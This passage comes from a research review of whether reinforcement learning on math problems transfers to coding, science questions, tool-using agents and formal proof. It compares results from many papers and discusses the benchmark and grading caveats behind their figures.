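Math training alone raised the coding scores by 3.0 to 6.8 points, between a third and two thirds of the total gain from math training followed by code training. Scores rose on every coding topic, but most on math-heavy ones such as counting and combinatorics, so some but not all of the transfer seems to come from the mathematics itself. Code training then added most on topics like strings, graphs and simulation.

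The code stage changed the AIME scores by at most one point in either direction. The standard error of the AIME 2024 scores is about 0.7 points, so these changes are close to noise. Code practice could still help math, because the models had just finished a long course of math training and may have had little left to gain from anything else.

According to the paper's abstract, math-only training raised AIME 2025 scores by 14.6 and 17.2 points. Those figures match the gains of the finished models, which had also been trained on code and then on math again. After the first math stage, the gains were 13.5 and 13.2 points.

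Chen and colleagues also gave their trained 7B model up to 1,024 attempts at each LiveCodeBench v6 problem. It beat the starting model by about 10 points at every number of attempts, so training had widened the range of problems it could solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that math training alone barely widened this range on a coding test. Code practice may explain the difference, but the two groups used different starting models, and Chen and colleagues tested their model after both math and code training.

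### Training on real software changes

In *SWE-RL*, a project at Meta, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to fix bugs in real software. For each problem, the model received a bug report and the relevant files. Running each project's tests would have required a lot of computation, so the reward was a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the text of the model's edit matched the human programmer's. A badly formatted edit scored −1.

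They trained a second copy by SFT on written solutions to the same bugs, mixed with general coding and chat data. They tested both copies on other tasks. In HumanEval+, the model writes short Python functions, and in BigCodeBench-Hard it writes programs that use software libraries. In CRUXEval, it predicts a program's input or output. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test | Start | After RL | After SFT |
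|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (two versions) | 28.4 / 29.1 | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 |
| CRUXEval, predict the input | 60.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| CRUXEval, predict the output | 61.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| MMLU | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

The math result depends on how strictly the answers are marked. When Wei and colleagues accepted answers in only one particular form, reinforcement learning on software raised the MATH score by 10.5 points. When they also accepted answers in a box, the gain shrank to 2.8 points. Nearly three quarters of the apparent transfer from software to math therefore came from the model following the requested format more reliably. Lenient marking also removes the evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) damaged the model's math, since a loss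 of 9.2 points becomes a gain of 0.8.

The abstract lists library use among the improved skills, but the library-use scores are identical before and after training. The remaining gains are small in math and in writing functions, and large in tracing what a program does, which is still a task about code.

### Code tasks that the model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model sets its own tasks and solves them, using no collected problems. In the basic case, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out either the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself from some examples of what it does.

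The solver's reward depends on whether it gets the right answer. The reward for setting a task is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. A task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time therefore earns 0.75. The researchers supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

This self-play, in which the model set and solved its own code puzzles, raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 10.9 points on six math tests (from 27.5 to 38.4) and by 3.2 points on three coding tests (from 52.0 to 55.2). SimpleRL-Zoo trained the same base model on math alone, using 8,500 problems, and its model gained about as much on the same math tests (11.0 points) and 2.0 points on the coding tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero also trained it on math alone, using 57,000 problems, and its model gained 14.1 points in math and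 3.6 in coding.

It is harder to say how much of this gain is better reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, scores 37.0 on those math tests without this training. Ordinary post-training, which probably includes some math practice, can thus raise a base model's score by about ten points.

The same problem affects a comparison that Zhao and colleagues emphasise. They compare their math gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models that other teams had trained on collected coding problems. Four of those six started from the instruction-tuned model, which had much less to gain. The other two started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model specialised in code, as did the self-play run that gained 15.2 points. Those two models gained 3.6 and 4.6 points in math, so self-play still did better, but by less than the 0.65 average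 suggests.

The type of code task may explain it. Predicting a program's output means calculating step by step, much like doing arithmetic and algebra, whereas writing a program leaves the calculating to the computer. In *Teaching LLM to Reason*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something similar by training models to solve about 2,400 programming problems for particular inputs in words, without writing code. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.8 to 75.2 on MATH and from 28.5 to 36.8 on LiveCodeBench, but gained only 3.0 points on the KOR-Bench logic puzzles. The MATH result is slightly inflated because they used the MATH test to help choose which version of the model to keep.

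Bao and colleagues also trained the 7B model that NVIDIA started from. It gained 3.1 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 10.4 and 13.5 from NVIDIA's math training. On LiveCodeBench it gained 4.8 points, similar to the gain from math training. The two teams trained for different lengths and tested separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that once a model reasons at length, practice on algorithms no longer substitutes for practice on math.

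### Six subjects compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. (This paper is separate from the Qwen and Gemma experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues.) They used 3,000 problems each from math, code, science, logic puzzles, program simulation and table reading. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B and one of Qwen2.5-32B on each subject, and another copy of each model on all 18,000 problems.

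Math, code and science scores rose substantially even when the model had trained on a different subject. Scores on logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the model had trained on that subject, although table scores in the 32B model rose a little after other training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that base models have seen a lot of math, code and science in pretraining, so training on almost any subject brings out skills they already have. Logic puzzles are rarer in pretraining data, so the model has to learn the skill.

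Part of the same pattern could come from the models learning to answer in the expected format. The researchers trained every copy until its scores levelled off, which gave each one time to learn to follow instructions. This makes the copies comparable, but their gains are measured against the base model without this training, so they still include any improvement from formatting answers correctly. Transfer was strongest on easy tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval, and weak on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Learning the format would produce this difference, because it only helps on problems the model could already solve.

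The copy trained on all six subjects did about as well on each subject as the copy trained only on that subject, and sometimes better. It trained on six times as many problems in total, but the subjects showed little sign of interfering with one another.

The difficulty of the math problems also affected the result. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on their full range of problems and another on a harder subset. The subset excluded problems that a weak model almost always solved and problems that a much stronger model never solved. Problems in the second group often had wrong answer keys.

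| Test | All math problems | Harder math problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC (contest math) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (several tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Training on harder problems made the model better at math but worse at simple coding. It solved about 15 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems, and the drop came suddenly after roughly 100 steps, so a repeat run might look different. Developers who want high contest scores often filter out easier problems, as NVIDIA's team did in the later stages of its math training. If this result holds, the training sets that produce the best math scores may not transfer best to other skills.

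Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained 7B and 32B models on the full mixture of 92,000 problems and compared them with the SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which had trained only on math. The 7B mixed model scored 16.5 on LiveCodeBench, against 5.5 and 6.7 for the math-only models. It scored about the same as them on AIME 2024 and lower on MATH500. Among the 32B models, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5 on AIME 2024, against 34.9 for the mixed model, so training on a broad mixture can reduce math performance somewhat.

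The largest gap was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and owns what. The mixed models scored 39.4 (7B) and 45.2 (32B), while every math-only model scored 1.2 or less. The mixed models clearly learned to solve these puzzles, but the math-only models' scores are probably too low to reflect how much logic they had picked up. The test gives partial credit, and the researchers' training puzzles had at least ten objects to place. If the test puzzles were of similar size, filling in the grid at random would get 7% to 10% of it right. The scoring program probably couldn't read most of the math-only models' answers, or the models ran out of space before giving one.

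Scores from different papers are also hard to combine. Zhao and colleagues measured Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B model at 22.0 on LiveCodeBench, while Cheng, Hao and colleagues measured it at 5.5. The two teams used different sets of problems and different sampling settings.

### Games against math and code

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026) compared three copies of the model Qwen3.5-4B, one trained on 100 games, one on 100 math problems and one on 100 coding problems. The games include Snake, mazes and simplified arcade games, with the screen drawn as a grid of text characters. The model reads the grid, chooses a move and sees the result.

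All the models were tested on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated exercises in algebra, geometry, graphs, games and other areas. The models had three attempts at each of 3,100 problems. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, the starting model got 56.0% right. Code training raised this to 59.0%, math training to 62.3% and game training to 63.5%.

Training on games beat training on math by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval covers only chance variation in testing, because the researchers trained each model once, and another training run could easily shift the result by a point. The order also changes with the length limit. Math training was ahead at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the difference at 16,000 was too small to show which was better. The math-trained model also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts, though that difference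 was within the margin of error.

Much of the gain over the starting model may come from finishing answers within the length limit. The starting model hit the limit on 22.6% of its answers, compared with 6.5% for the game-trained model, whose answers were about a third shorter on average. Math and code training also reduced unfinished answers.

With only 100 problems per subject, the experiment can show that a very small training set is enough to change a model's general behaviour, but not which subject would be best at full scale. Each step used 1,024 attempts, so 100 steps on 100 fixed problems comes to about 1,000 attempts at each problem, compared with about 24 for Huan and colleagues, who used 47,000 problems. The math model's reward rose quickly and then levelled off, as one would expect with so few problems. The games produced a new situation each time, so the game-trained model had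 more varied training. A fairer comparison would give math and code thousands of problems each.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also gave the starting model and the game-trained model harder tests outside Reasoning Gym. Accuracy went from 78.6% to 78.4% on 183 recent competition math problems, and from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The SWE-bench drop could be chance. Game training improved scores on short generated exercises but had no clear effect on contest math or software work. The researchers also cite another team's project, ViGaL, in which training on visual arcade games improved scores on MathVista, a test of math questions with pictures.

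### Results that can be compared directly

The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. All rows for the same starting model use the same tests. The math and code columns are the averages from *Absolute Zero*, and a dash means there is no comparable result.

| Starting model | Trained on | Math | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 math problems | +11.0 | +2.0 | – |
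| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 math problems | +14.1 | +3.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | code self-play | +10.9 | +3.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | math problems | +3.8 | +5.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | code self-play | +3.4 | +3.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 math problems | – | – | +6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 coding problems | – | – | +2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 games | – | – | +7.4 |

In two of the three comparisons with self-play, math training improved coding more than practice on code did. Math scores depended more on the starting model than on the training subject. Qwen2.5-7B gained 11 to 14 points whichever way researchers trained it, and Llama-3.1-8B gained less than 4.

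## Do science questions and tool-using agents need training of their own?

Science questions often depend on facts, and using tools means taking actions and dealing with the results, neither of which a math problem requires. Still, math practice alone gives small models much of the gain on science questions that practice on many subjects would give. It helps less when the answer is a fact the model hasn't learned. There are far fewer experiments on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, but they suggest that tool use needs practice of its own.

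### Math alone against many subjects

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison in *General-Reasoner*. They collected about 230,000 questions with short, checkable answers from educational websites, covering physics, chemistry, finance, the humanities and university-level mathematics. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on all the subjects, and trained another copy of each on math questions only.

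Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with three collections of math questions and three of other questions. Their best mixture overall had two non-math questions for every math question.

Both teams used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. The last column averages each team's own math tests, so its scores are comparable only within a study.

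| Study | Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SuperGPQA | Math average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 7B | none (start) | 47.7 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| | math only | 56.9 | 32.8 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| | all subjects | 58.9 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| Ma and colleagues, 14B | none (start) | 53.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| | math only | 64.8 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 48.6 |
| | all subjects | 66.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 53.9 |
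| Akter and colleagues, 7B | none (start) | 45.0 | 31.8 | 25.4 | 44.2 |
| | math only | 54.3 | 38.6 | 27.7 | 74.3 |
| | non-math only | 52.1 | 37.1 | 27.4 | 63.6 |
| | best mixture | 57.8 | 38.6 | 29.2 | 71.3 |

Math-only training produced 72% to 86% of the MMLU-Pro gain that broader training produced, but only 41% to 61% of the SuperGPQA gain. The GPQA results are less clear. In Akter and colleagues' study, the math-only model and the model trained on the best mixture got the same score. Ma and colleagues' 14B model scored 4.5 points higher when trained on all subjects than on math alone, a difference of about nine of the 198 questions. They report two different GPQA scores for the 7B model trained on all subjects, 34.3 and 38.8, so its advantage over math-only training is either 1.5 or 6 points.

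The 11.3-point GPQA gain in Akter and colleagues' abstract comes from a different mixture than the one in the table. The abstract's gains come from three mixtures, and no single model achieved all of them.

As in the self-play experiments on code, ordinary post-training would have done about as well as training on math alone. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.0 on MMLU-Pro, 33.8 on GPQA and 30.7 on SuperGPQA, slightly above their math-only 7B model on all three. Models trained on all subjects beat the instruction-tuned models on all three tests, though sometimes by very little.

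Which math problems the model trained on mattered more than whether it trained on math alone or on many subjects. Akter and colleagues also trained a copy of the 7B model on each collection separately. On MMLU-Pro, the copy trained on NuminaMath, a large collection of contest and school problems, rose from 45.0 to 52.1. The copy trained on the MATH collection fell to 31.6, and one trained on machine-written math problems fell to 28.1. On GPQA, these two copies scored 21.7 and 18.7, below the 25 expected from guessing among the four options. They had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognize, rather than forgotten science.

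### Checking answers outside mathematics

Akter and colleagues found that training only on math led to a higher average score on the five non-math tests than training only on non-math questions (51.2 versus 49.2). They concluded that a model needs some math practice to do its best on general reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the checker was worse outside mathematics. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to write both the option's letter and its full text, and the checker compared this with the correct answer word for word, so a correct answer in slightly different words got no reward. When Akter and colleagues asked for the letter alone, the average for training on non-math data alone rose from 49.2 to 51.0, almost the same as for math-only training.

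Ma and colleagues measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%, while a small model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. For example, the rule-based checker rejected "4.9 N·m" when the expected answer was "4.9 J", although the two are equal.

With a rule-based checker, more training can lower a model's score. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, after removing the answer options. The model scored 15.0 before training. With a rule-based checker, it scored 26.2 after training on 20,000 questions but 16.9 after 100,000. With a trained checking model, its score rose from 30.8 to 35.0 over the same range. So part of the reason math practice appears to transfer better than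 practice in other subjects is that numbers are easier to check.

Models trained on a mixture of subjects don't always beat models trained only on math at science questions. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on a mixture of six subjects and tested them on GPQA. At 7 billion parameters, their mixed model scored 40.8, against 37.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 36.0 for SimpleRL, both trained only on math. At 32 billion, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 55.7, the mixed model 50.6 and SimpleRL 46.5. Different teams trained these models on different amounts of data, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of subject.

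*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) adds general chat requests to the training. Its 14B model scored 92.4 on MATH500 and 38.2 on AIME 2025, compared with 87.8 and 38.0 for Huan and colleagues' math-only model, which started from the same model family. The newer model scored far higher on chat and writing tests, which math-only training does not cover.

### Facts that a model can't reason out

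One likely reason Hu and colleagues' math-trained model got worse at knowledge questions is that it lacked the facts it needed. RLVR can teach a fact only if one of the model's attempts happens to state it and earns a reward, so most of what a model knows about medicine or law has to come from pretraining.

Akter and colleagues' scores on the original MMLU fit this account. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, while MMLU-Pro has more questions that take several steps. Their starting model scored 74.2 on MMLU, and none of their mixtures raised that by more than 0.8 points, though the same training raised the MMLU-Pro score by 7 to 13 points. The MMLU score still had room to rise, since larger models score above 85.

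Ma and colleagues' breakdown of MMLU-Pro by subject shows the same pattern in more detail. The table compares the 14B starting model, SimpleRL's math-only version, and Ma and colleagues' model trained on all subjects.

| Subject | Start | Math only | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 52.9 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| Chemistry | 52.8 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Engineering | 36.0 | 49.8 | 54.8 |
| History | 44.4 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
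| Health | 56.5 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Law | 31.9 | 37.2 | 39.7 |

Math training raised scores in physics, chemistry and engineering by about 14 points each, in health by 7.6 and in law by 5.3. Training on all subjects added only 1.2 more points in health and 2.5 in law. So practice on medical or legal questions doesn't remove the limit in those subjects either, at least at this scale.

Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, compared its own pretrained model with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. The two were almost equal at programming, scoring 50.5 and 50.4 on LiveCodeBench, but on questions about Russian law Yandex's model scored 49.6 and Qwen's scored 27.9. Yandex chose much of its pretraining text with Russian users in mind, and its model has more than twice as many parameters in which to store facts.

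Su and colleagues' results are probably a weaker counterexample than they seem. Their 7B model went from 15.0 to 35.0 on exams in dozens of subjects. Practice can bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the trained model also beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 22.6 and almost certainly knows more, since it has ten times as many parameters. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so a good part of the gain was probably learning how these exams word their answers.

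### More guessing after training

A reward based only on the final answer treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a question it can't answer, guessing right once by luck, guessing wrong six times and saying "I don't know" once. GRPO would score the lucky guess +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts −0.38. Training therefore makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to admit that it doesn't know.

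Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models declined to answer math problems that were unanswerable because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could cut that rate by more than 80%. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models trained on outcomes also make more false or invented statements while reasoning, sometimes before reaching a correct final answer.

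Researchers disagree more about whether reasoning models are less truthful in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes growing evidence that they fabricate more, but says researchers dispute this for fully post-trained models. In the math-only experiments, scores on recognizing fabrications rose in Huan and colleagues' run and fell in both runs by Cheng, Huang and colleagues. The evidence that models become less willing to decline a question is stronger than the evidence that they state more falsehoods on ordinary questions.

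Changing the reward can reduce guessing. The training method in *REIN* (2026) separates reasoning errors from errors caused by missing facts, and rewards the model for saying that it doesn't know when none of its sampled attempts is correct. This cut an approximate measure of invented answers by 58% to 72% compared with the starting models, and the trained models still attempted 86% to 91% of questions.

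### What agent tasks add

To fix a bug, an agent has to find the relevant files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages, try again, and decide when the job is finished. In a math problem, all the information is there at the start and nothing changes while the model reasons. But an agent's actions change its surroundings, and some, such as deleting a file, are hard to undo.

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes a 50-step task 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs half its mistakes, that rises to about 61%. Practice at recovery can therefore matter as much as practice at the individual steps.

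*rStar2-Agent* (2025) shows that a model can learn to call software functions correctly with almost no ability in contest mathematics. Its training started with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 222,000 examples of function calls, instruction following and chat, without long reasoning. The resulting model scored 63.1 on BFCL v3, a test of function calling, slightly above the 61.5 of the finished Qwen3-14B. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, it scored 0, compared with 70.4 for the finished model. Calling functions correctly is only a small part of an agent's work, however.

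The next stage was reinforcement learning on 42,000 math problems, in which the model could write and run Python code. This is still math training, but the model also takes actions and reads the results. Error messages often had nothing to do with the math, and the model could spend much of its effort fixing the code.

Rewarding only the final answer left some faults uncorrected. Among attempts that reached the right answer, the share of tool calls with errors fell at first, then levelled off at about 10% for the 14B model and 15% for a 32B model. In some attempts, the model also kept reasoning after it had given an answer. To fix these faults, the researchers generated twice as many attempts as they needed and kept half, choosing wrong attempts at random but favouring correct ones with few tool errors and a clean ending. Tool errors then fell further, and the models' answers became shorter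 and more accurate.

There is little sign that math practice without tools improves tool use. On the small ToolUse test, Qwen got worse after math training and Gemma got better. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that as reinforcement learning on the GSM8K word problems raised accuracy, it also increased tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool or calls an unsuitable one. The researchers attribute this to the strengthening of confident step-by-step reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer could have the same effect, because it never favours admitting that no suitable tool exists, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

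The Alice AI Team reached a similar conclusion with a larger model. It found that reasoning examples alone were not enough for strong performance as an agent, and that adding records of tool use to pretraining improved the results of later supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team was reporting on its own model, and the reasoning examples covered more than mathematics, so the finding bears only indirectly on math training.

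Some developers include math in agent training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) mixes 4,000 hard search or math problems into practice with simulated tools, on the view that agents need strong reasoning. The researchers worried that purely abstract problems would fit badly with tool tasks full of everyday detail, so they had a larger model rewrite them as realistic scenarios and kept only the rewritten problems that it solved the same way three times. This shows what developers expect to help, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of training with and without the math.

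Direct tests of whether math training helps tool-using agents seem to be rare. Neither Huan and colleagues nor Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested software repair or web browsing. The obvious experiment is to train a general-purpose model on math alone, then compare it with the starting model on how many real bugs it fixes and how many web tasks it completes.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested the opposite direction, with a clearer result. It started with Qwen3-8B and trained it only on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. Imitating recorded solutions lowered the model's GPQA score by 6.9 points. When reinforcement learning followed the imitation, scores on GPQA and MATH500 stayed about the same as the original model's. The paper's own method, which adds a form of reinforcement learning meant to teach critical judgment, gave the highest scores of the models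 tested, 87.7 on MATH500 and 53.4 on GPQA. Training as an agent therefore didn't have to lower the model's math or science scores, and imitation was again the riskier way to train.

### How the strongest models' scores move together

The largest developers don't publish their training mixtures, so outsiders can't run these comparisons on their models. But outsiders can check whether models that do well in mathematics also do well as agents. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, does this with scores from 39 benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

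The analysis uses principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum accounts for about half of the variation, and all its weights are positive. GPQA has a weight of 0.30, a mock AIME exam 0.28, SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) 0.23 and FrontierMath's hardest tier (research-level problems) 0.19. A model that scores well on one of these therefore tends to score well on the others.

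The second component is weaker and only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to agent tests, including 0.42 for The Agent Company (simulated office work) and 0.35 for OSWorld (operating a computer), and negative weights to two vision tests and FrontierMath's hardest tier (−0.26). The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, which explains the title.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs most tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers train all of them because customers want them. The Claude pattern slightly favors the second explanation, since Anthropic invested in coding agents and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced math.

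The second component does not simply contrast agents with mathematics, because the models at its other end include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which was strong at advanced math. The first component may also look larger than it is. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which tends to make scores more alike. It also notes that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost every task.

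Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses newer data, from May 2026, to compare each Claude model's math and software scores with its overall score. Most generations did better on software and worse on math than their overall scores would predict. But the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point of their overall scores, a smaller gap than earlier models had. Anthropic may have added more math training, or gains from other training may have carried over to math, and the scores would look the same either way.

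## Does training against a proof checker transfer less than ordinary math training?

Training against a proof checker probably transfers less than ordinary math training, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would train one copy of a general-purpose model on Lean proofs and another on ordinary math problems, using equal computation, then test both on the same coding, science and tool-use tasks. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. Researchers have instead compared existing provers with general-purpose models on mathematics. The provers reasoned less well in ordinary language, but the models also differed in training data, training method and amount of training.

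A fair experiment would be hard to design. General-purpose models rarely write valid Lean proofs, so developers usually fine-tune them to imitate existing proofs before starting reinforcement learning. In the math-only experiments, imitation damaged other skills more than reinforcement learning did. If only the copy of the model trained on Lean went through an imitation stage, it would be unclear whether a later loss in other skills came from the imitation or from the Lean reward.

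Equal computation is also hard to define. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, its largest model writes an average of 762 tokens on a miniF2F problem when it gives only the proof and 6,752 when it reasons in words first. Two runs with the same number of attempts could therefore differ almost ninefold in the number of tokens they generate.

### A prover on ordinary math problems

*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) presents a specialised prover trained from Qwen2.5-72B with large-scale reinforcement learning. Its developers also released smaller versions, including the 7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B.

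In *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) gave the 7B prover ordinary math problems without Lean. With a suitable prompt, it still wrote solutions in ordinary language. They compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a general math model they describe as its starting model.

| Model | MATH, Pass@1 | AIME 2024, Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
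|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Kimina 7B prover | 78.7 | 11.0 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 40.9 |
| Difference | −4.9 | −5.7 | −9.2 | −11.3 | −5.8 |

The prover did worse on every measure. The MATH result is more reliable, because even the short version of that test has 500 problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, so the prover's losses on it amount to between two and three problems. Liang and colleagues give no error bars, and a single run over 30 problems can easily come out one or two problems higher or lower. The comparison model's four AIME scores match whole numbers of problems (5, 10, 13 and 14) but the prover's do not, so the researchers may have averaged over more runs for one model than the other.

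Liang and colleagues blame the Lean reward, which they think teaches a model to rely on automatic tactics instead of thinking a problem through. But the 7B prover may never have trained on that reward, because the "Distill" in its name refers to distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Featherless' *Kimina Prover Preview Distill 7B* (2025), a hosting company's page about the model, calls it a distillation of Kimina-Prover-Preview. Slides about Kimina-Prover on the website of ICERM (2025), a mathematics institute at Brown University, also list it as a distilled model.

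If so, the 72B model learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs, and the 7B model learned by imitating the 72B model. The 7B model's losses could then be the usual effect of supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions. The developers may have added reinforcement learning afterwards, as DeepSeek did with the small version of its own prover, but neither description mentions it.

The starting model is also in doubt. A mirrored copy of the Hugging Face card for AI-MO's *Kimina Prover Preview Distill 7B* lists Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, not Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. If the card is right, Liang and colleagues compared the prover with a related model that had received far more math training, so their table doesn't show the same model before and after prover training.

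The prover's 78.7 on MATH could count as forgetting or as substantial transfer, depending on which model its developers started from. Bao and colleagues, who trained models to work through programming problems in words, measured Qwen2.5-7B at 49.8. Against that baseline, the prover's score would be a gain of about 29 points instead of a loss of 5. Some of that gain would come from learning the answer format, and the two teams tested separately.

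### Three models from one base

Three DeepSeek models allow a better comparison because they share a base model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose chat model, DeepSeek-R1 is a general-purpose model trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a specialised prover.

DeepSeek built up the training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in rounds. In each round, the prover attempted theorems it had not yet solved, and DeepSeek added every proof that Lean accepted to the data and fine-tuned the prover on the enlarged set. For some harder theorems, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a plan in ordinary language and a Lean outline with `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, at the end of each step. A 7B prover then tried to prove each step. When it succeeded on all of them, DeepSeek combined the steps into a complete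 proof and put V3's plan before it. This produced only hundreds of examples, but they were the ones that showed the model how to go from reasoning in words to a proof in Lean.

After fine-tuning V3-Base on both kinds of data, the developers trained it with GRPO on 256 theorems per iteration, with 32 attempts at each theorem and up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The reward was the usual 1 or 0, but early in the run they also penalised proofs that left out steps from the model's own plan.

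GRPO gives the plan the same score as the Lean code that follows it, so a sound plan becomes less probable if the code misnames one library theorem.

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models reason in words on the way to a formal proof, using algebra theorems written in Lean. Its FATE-H part has 100 problems from honors and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. The researchers asked for Lean proofs, but the reasoning models whose full output they could see always worked out a proof in ordinary language first. Mathematicians graded this informal proof from one attempt per problem, while Lean checked the formal proofs, with 64 attempts allowed.

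| Model | FATE-H, informal | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, informal | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) | 39 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | 48 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimina-Prover (72B) | 35 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

For comparison, PhD students and postdocs in algebra, given two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems they received. R1's informal proofs were correct far more often than any prover's. Its 32-point lead over DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on FATE-H is much too large to be due to chance.

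DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model from the same base as the prover, got 40% of its informal proofs on FATE-H right, almost the same as the prover's 39%. So the prover didn't reason worse than V3, but it lacked the improvement that R1 had gained. FATE is therefore evidence that training on Lean proofs added less to informal reasoning than R1's training did, not evidence of forgetting. With 100 problems and one attempt at each, though, the test could easily miss a true difference of 10 points between V3 and the prover.

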